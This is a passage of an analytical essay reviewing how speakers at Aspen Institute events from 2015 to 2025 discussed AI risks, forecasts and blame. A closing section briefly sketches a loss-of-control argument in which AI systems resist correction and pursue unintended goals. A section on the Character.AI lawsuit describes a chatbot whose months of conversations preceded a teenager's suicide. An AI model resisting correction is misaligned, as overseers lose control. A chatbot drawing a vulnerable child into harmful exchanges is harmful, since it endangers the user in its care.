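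In November 2026 he still called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, according to Abhijith M B (2026) in *Really, really nervous*. The same article notes that Microsoft was racing to build frontier models and adding AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to Windows 11. This does not prove that he has broken his word, since an agent that tidies someone's files is far from a system that sets its own goals, but it shows that the remark about friction revealed little about Microsoft's plans.

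### Kai-Fu Lee in 2020

Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher turned investor, spoke to Nicholas Thompson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, at the online festival in June 2020. According to the Aspen Institute summary, Lee gave AI a B-minus for its performance in the Covid-19 pandemic. He said it had helped trace contacts and contain the virus in China, where he lived and worked. He expected AI to do much better in the next pandemic and to transform health care, and he thought Covid-19 would speed up automation across the economy.

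The main risk described in the summary is the conflict between privacy and public health. Contact tracing, Lee's best example of success, also illustrates that risk because it works by finding out whom people have met. Lee also had a financial interest in being optimistic, since he headed the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. The summary of another interview, SALT's *Kai-Fu Lee*, contains the bolder claim that AI can analyse bodily function "far more accurately than physicians".

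Lee's forecasts have had mixed results. The first remains untested because there has been no comparable pandemic. He was right to expect more automation, but the pandemic was probably not the main cause, since much of the automation has come from generative AI, which became widely available only after ChatGPT. The revolution he predicted in health care is harder to judge, but a hospital group at the 2025 festival was still presenting it as something to look forward to.

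### James Manyika in 2023

The Google executive James Manyika discussed AI safeguards with the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman in an episode dated November 9, 2023 (Aspen Institute, *How Do We Put Guardrails on A.I.?*, 2023). The organisers focus mainly on misuse in their text for Aspen Ideas Festival's *How Do We Put Guardrails on A.I.?* They warn that people can turn powerful tools to "malicious and nefarious purposes" and say society should keep AI "assistive rather than weaponized". They also mention "runaway negative outcomes", but the phrase describes bad consequences in general and does not necessarily refer to a system that escapes control.

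Under this framing, most of the blame falls on bad users, and little falls on companies that release products too early. In the one published quotation from him, Manyika calls for "a collective conversation between all of us, governments, and citizens". The quotation contains no dated forecast to check and no account of what a company should do if the conversation goes against it.

Manyika was also vice chair of President Biden's National AI Advisory Committee, so he was advising the government on an industry in which he was a senior executive. Google helped pay for the festival where he spoke.

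## Talks and panels by researchers, officials and critics

Manyika had already discussed AI at the festival in 2017, on the panel about robots taking jobs, when he worked at the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm. On the festival's page for the session, the organisers cite an estimate, without a source, that "50 percent of today's work activities will be automated" by 2055. Manyika and his colleagues had published almost the same figure that January, but they wrote that machines could take over half of today's activities by 2055, give or take 20 years. The organisers omitted that margin and presented the possibility as a certainty.

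An activity is only part of a job. A nurse keeps records, gives injections and calms frightened patients, and software might take over only the records. The McKinsey researchers thought machines could fully replace fewer than 5% of occupations. The organisers said some jobs would change and others would vanish, though they also asked which were "doomed". One panellist, Jeff Wong, was head of innovation at EY, an underwriter of the festival. EY advises companies on new technology, so it benefits if they expect a large change.

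A second panel, on AI and business, followed on July 1, 2017, with Thomas Friedman and two MIT researchers, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Its speakers were different from those on the panel that began with doomsday, so the two were separate events, and the 2017 festival had eight AI sessions. In the description, part of which also appears on PBS SoCal, the organisers quoted an unnamed chief executive: "Everything invented in the past 150 years will be reinvented using AI". The prediction was for the next 15 years, or by 2032. It will be hard to judge whether it came true, because "reinvented" could describe both a driverless car and a bicycle whose frame was designed with the help of software.

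The Aspen Ideas Festival guide for 2025 lists a similar panel, "Hardwired for Change: How AI Shapes the Future Economy". The speakers were Teresa Carlson, a former Amazon executive; Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds AI projects; Todd McCracken, of a small-business association; and Alexandra Mousavizadeh, whose company ranks banks on their use of AI. The panel included a representative of small employers but none of employees.

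### How far to trust machine learning

Arati Prabhakar spoke at the festival in the summer of 2017, having run DARPA, the US defence department's agency for early-stage research, until that January. Aspen Ideas has a 56-minute recording of the session, and the organisers titled one clip from it with a question about whether machine learning is "magic pixie dust" or trustworthy.

In the description, they looked forward to systems that would identify causes, not just correlations. Researchers predicting deaths from pneumonia, for example, found that their model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, so more of them survived. The correlation was real, but a doctor who relied on it might have sent the patients home.

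Prabhakar used the pixie-dust phrase again the following year, in an interview with the Pew Charitable Trusts (2018). She said machine-learning technologies "have power, but also limitations" and warned against "extrapolating out beyond where the technology actually is". Her advice was reasonable in 2018, but following it too strictly would have led people to underestimate how much the technology would improve by the time ChatGPT was released in 2022.

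By July 2023 Prabhakar was President Biden's science adviser and had changed her emphasis. In the transcript of the Aspen Security Forum's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she calls AI "the most powerful technological force of our times" and expects people to use it "for good and for ill". The Forum warns that software produced the transcript, so the wording may be slightly off. Kent Walker of Google was on the same panel, two days before the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from Google and six other companies.

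The Aspen Ideas Festival's organisers announced the 2017 session "Now, Next, and Never Gonna Happen" without naming anything specific that AI would never do. Gary Marcus, who was on two other panels that year, was more specific in his *New York Times* article "Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck", where he argued that the field had made little progress towards the flexibility of human thought and needed new ideas. The Aspen Institute recommended the article to listeners of one of his panels.

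In June 2017, the month that year's festival began, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most later language models. AI systems now write software and prove theorems, so the field was not stuck. Marcus's doubts about reliability have held up better, since language models still sometimes make up facts.

The long session on machines and morality dealt with a different problem, biased software. The Aspen Ideas Festival page lists Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate researcher at MIT, among the speakers. Early in 2018 she and Timnit Gebru published tests of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women and for less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. These errors did not involve misuse or loss of control. Better training photographs and separate tests for each group could fix much of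 the problem.

On June 30, 2017, according to PBS SoCal, a panel discussed robots that kill for 53 minutes. In the description, the organisers asked what it means to give a robot "the power and authority to kill", and whether the laws of war should regulate such weapons. Those laws already require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military gain. Courts can try commanders who ignore these duties but cannot try robots, so much of the argument for new rules is about keeping a person responsible.

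### Raskin and the toxic molecules

Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Tristan Harris, spoke in the 2023 track on AI. The main account of his talk is Menconi's *Ideas Fest speakers focus on blinding advance of AI in society*. Raskin argued that AI was developing very fast and that models like ChatGPT had abilities "that even their creators did not program".

To illustrate the speed, Menconi notes that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. These figures measure how quickly people adopted ChatGPT, not how quickly AI was improving, and it helped that billions of people already had smartphones. The article also compares the three billion words a person meets in a lifetime with the one to ten trillion used to train a language model, which is at least 300 times as many. Menconi treats this as a sign of AI's advantage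 over people, but it could equally show that the models learn inefficiently, since children learn from far fewer words.

The point about unprogrammed abilities is true in a weak sense of almost everything a language model does, because developers train it to predict text rather than program its skills one by one. A stronger claim is that new abilities appear suddenly as models grow, so nobody can predict them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford had challenged this claim two months before the festival by showing that some of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a long sum earns no credit unless every digit is right, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. Even so, developers cannot use a smooth curve of average scores to predict which dangerous skill a user will discover next.

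Raskin's example was a drug-discovery model that, after a "minor tweak", generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The original study, published in 2022 by scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and their colleagues, supports the number but not the point about unplanned abilities. The scientists had built the model to avoid toxic molecules. They deliberately changed its goal to find out how easily someone could misuse it, and it produced what they intended. They made none of the molecules, so the toxicity was a prediction.

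The example is therefore about misuse, which calls for a different remedy than an ability the developers have not noticed. Restricting who can use a model, and for what, would help against someone who wants poisons. It would help less with an unnoticed ability, which developers would have to look for before release. Raskin may have made the two points separately, and Menconi may have joined them in a short newspaper report. Menconi reports that Raskin called for vigilance, safeguards and limits on what AI should be allowed to do, but mentions no specific law or test.

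Raskin supports some uses of AI. He also co-founded the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that uses it to try to decode animal communication.

### Brain interfaces and ethics

Menconi contrasts Raskin's fears with a conversation between Tom Oxley and Andreas Forsland about devices that let people control a computer with brain signals. Software learns which patterns of brain activity go with an intended action, such as clicking a mouse, so that a paralysed person can perform that action by thought alone.

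Oxley spoke of the privacy and dignity that people lose when they lose the use of their bodies. A man who cannot type or speak clearly may need a carer's help to write to his wife. Forsland looked forward to using computers without hands or voice, and quoted Arthur C. Clarke's remark that advanced technology looks like magic. Both had products to promote. Menconi describes Oxley as a clinical instructor at Mount Sinai Hospital, but Oxley also ran Synchron, which develops a brain implant, and Forsland had founded a company that makes a headset.

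Reading brain signals can also take away people's privacy. In October 2023 the organisers released a podcast episode, "Who Can Track and Hack Our Brains?", and warned in its summary on Aspen Ideas that others might decode people's thoughts, "sometimes against our will". Menconi reports no such objection in the conversation with Oxley and Forsland, but they were talking about patients who would choose the device, which is an easier case than an employer requiring workers to wear one.

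The podcast "Forging a Path to Ethical AI" came out on February 21, 2024, between two festivals, so it was probably recorded in 2023. When presenting it, the organisers wrote that "we might still be able to prevent some potential damage" from generative AI. For the 2023 session "Governing A.I.: How Do We Get This Right?", they asked what people would say, 30 years later, that society had got right. This wording presupposes that humanity will survive, which the organisers had elsewhere treated as uncertain.

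### Chatbots and children

The 2025 guide lists Megan Garcia on "Raising Humans in an AI World", an 80-minute panel on June 26. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the company that October.

The other panellists were Michael Rich, a paediatrician who studies children's use of media, and Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer at the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Garcia. Nobody from Character.AI or Google, both defendants in the case, was on the programme. Their lawyers would probably have advised them not to attend while the case was open, but their absence meant the audience was likely to hear only one side.

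Garcia's lawyers argued that the chatbot was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn families about it. The defendants replied that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025, a month before the festival, the judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as speech.

Later in 2025 Garcia testified in Congress. So did Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son, Adam, had also died, according to WBUR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*. Around the same time, Marquez-Garrett told the podcast Scrolling 2 Death about three new lawsuits her firm had filed for families whose children had used Character.AI. In November the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

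Garcia then agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, according to a January 7, 2026 court filing that Duffy describes in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before they started Character.AI, and that Google later rehired them.

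The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days, until early April, to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). A settlement spares a family a trial, but it also means that parents who sue later will have the judge's early ruling to rely on and no jury verdict on whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

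Sherry Turkle had raised a related worry in her 2015 lecture. According to MPR News' *Who Do We Become When We Talk to Machines?* (2015), she argued that conversation is the most humanising thing people do, and that too much focus on robots reduces empathy. Her advice that people talk to each other more is sensible, but a lonely 14-year-old may not be able to follow it, and in any case Garcia's lawsuit was about what the company owed him.

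The day after Garcia's panel, teachers described a more hopeful use of AI by young people. Al Rabanera, who teaches in California, and Emily Kaye, an assistant principal at the KIPP charter schools, explained how they use it to help students. Peterson reports in *Teachers are ‘canary in coal mine’ in new AI age* that the psychologist Angela Duckworth said the most successful students use AI as an extension of their own work. This may be true, but it doesn't show that AI made them successful, because strong students tend to use any tool well. The two panels are also compatible, because a teacher who sets the task and reads the result provides supervision that a child alone with a phone at night doesn't have.

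### Brown and Crawford

On June 27, 2025, Brené Brown and Kate Crawford spoke to all attendees about AI and the human spirit. Brown, who studies emotions such as shame and courage, objected to experts who reassure people that what makes them human will keep them relevant. She thought this reassurance was dangerous because people are not especially good at the things that make them human. She said constant uncertainty leads people to protect themselves, which makes them less open to others.

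Crawford focused on industry, calling AI a technology of extraction because it depends on raw materials, human labour and personal data. She connected this with the emptiness that people feel around it. The first claim is easy to check, since chips need minerals and companies pay people to label data. The link to emptiness is much weaker, because cars and phones also depend on mines and low-paid work, but few people feel disconnected from others for that reason.

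The two encouraged the audience to choose real connection over the convenience of algorithms. This advice follows from what Brown said about self-protection, but it does little to address Crawford's complaint. Someone who gives up a chatbot and has dinner with friends may be happier, but the people who label data will earn the same as before. Higher pay for them, limits on mining or a right to refuse the use of personal data would address her complaint more directly.

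### Who causes the harm

The speakers disagreed about whom to blame, and this partly followed their jobs.

| Speaker | Source of the harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prabhakar, 2017–2023 | People who overrate AI or use it badly | Realistic expectations; government action with companies |
| Raskin, 2023 | Abilities that developers did not plan, though his example was misuse | Safeguards and limits on use |
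| Brown, 2025 | People's habit of protecting themselves under uncertainty | Closer relationships |
| Crawford, 2025 | An industry that depends on extraction | Also closer relationships |
| Garcia, in her lawsuit | The companies behind the chatbot | Damages |

Prabhakar attributed much of the danger to users, as Manyika did when he was at Google. Critics were more likely to blame companies, and few speakers blamed the machine itself. In 2019 Amy Webb was promoting a book about how "tech titans" and their machines could warp humanity. She told the audience that one could spend three hours on the ways AI was hurting people in the criminal justice system, according to the festival's highlights. Both sides can be right, because a company can release a careless product that someone else then misuses.

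That would be central to a full case for loss of control, which would have to include arguments that developers will build systems able to resist correction, that such systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will fail to notice or stop them in time. The published accounts of these talks contain only parts of this case. The 2019 warning about machines' goals was in the description of Webb's session but not in the published highlights. Raskin's point about unplanned abilities supports the last step, since developers cannot guard against a skill they do not know about. It does not establish the second, because a model can unexpectedly learn chemistry without acquiring a goal of its own.

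None of the accounts reports a reply on stage to either of them. The full recordings may contain more, especially in the questions at the end, but the format makes a complete argument unlikely. "Hardwired for Change" had four speakers, a moderator and 50 minutes, so each person had about ten minutes without audience questions. That is enough time for a forecast and an example, but too little to define loss of control, give the evidence for each step and answer a skeptic.

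Panels are mainly evidence of what speakers thought would persuade an educated audience. Raskin talked about poisons generated by a drug model, and Oxley talked about disabled patients. Both examples are memorable enough to be included in a short news report. Qualifications are more likely to be left out, such as that the scientists had changed the drug model's goal themselves.

The Institute's principles, printed in the 2025 guide, favour "the open confrontation of ideas and their messengers", but the organisers often put speakers with different views on AI in separate sessions. Raskin gave his own presentation while Oxley and Forsland talked to each other, and Brown appeared with another critic. Arjun Gupta, a venture capitalist and Aspen Institute board member, told Menconi in 2023 that AI was only at "the first pitch of the first innings". Two years later, the organisers had him lead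 the roundtable on separating facts about AI from fiction, with no other speaker listed.
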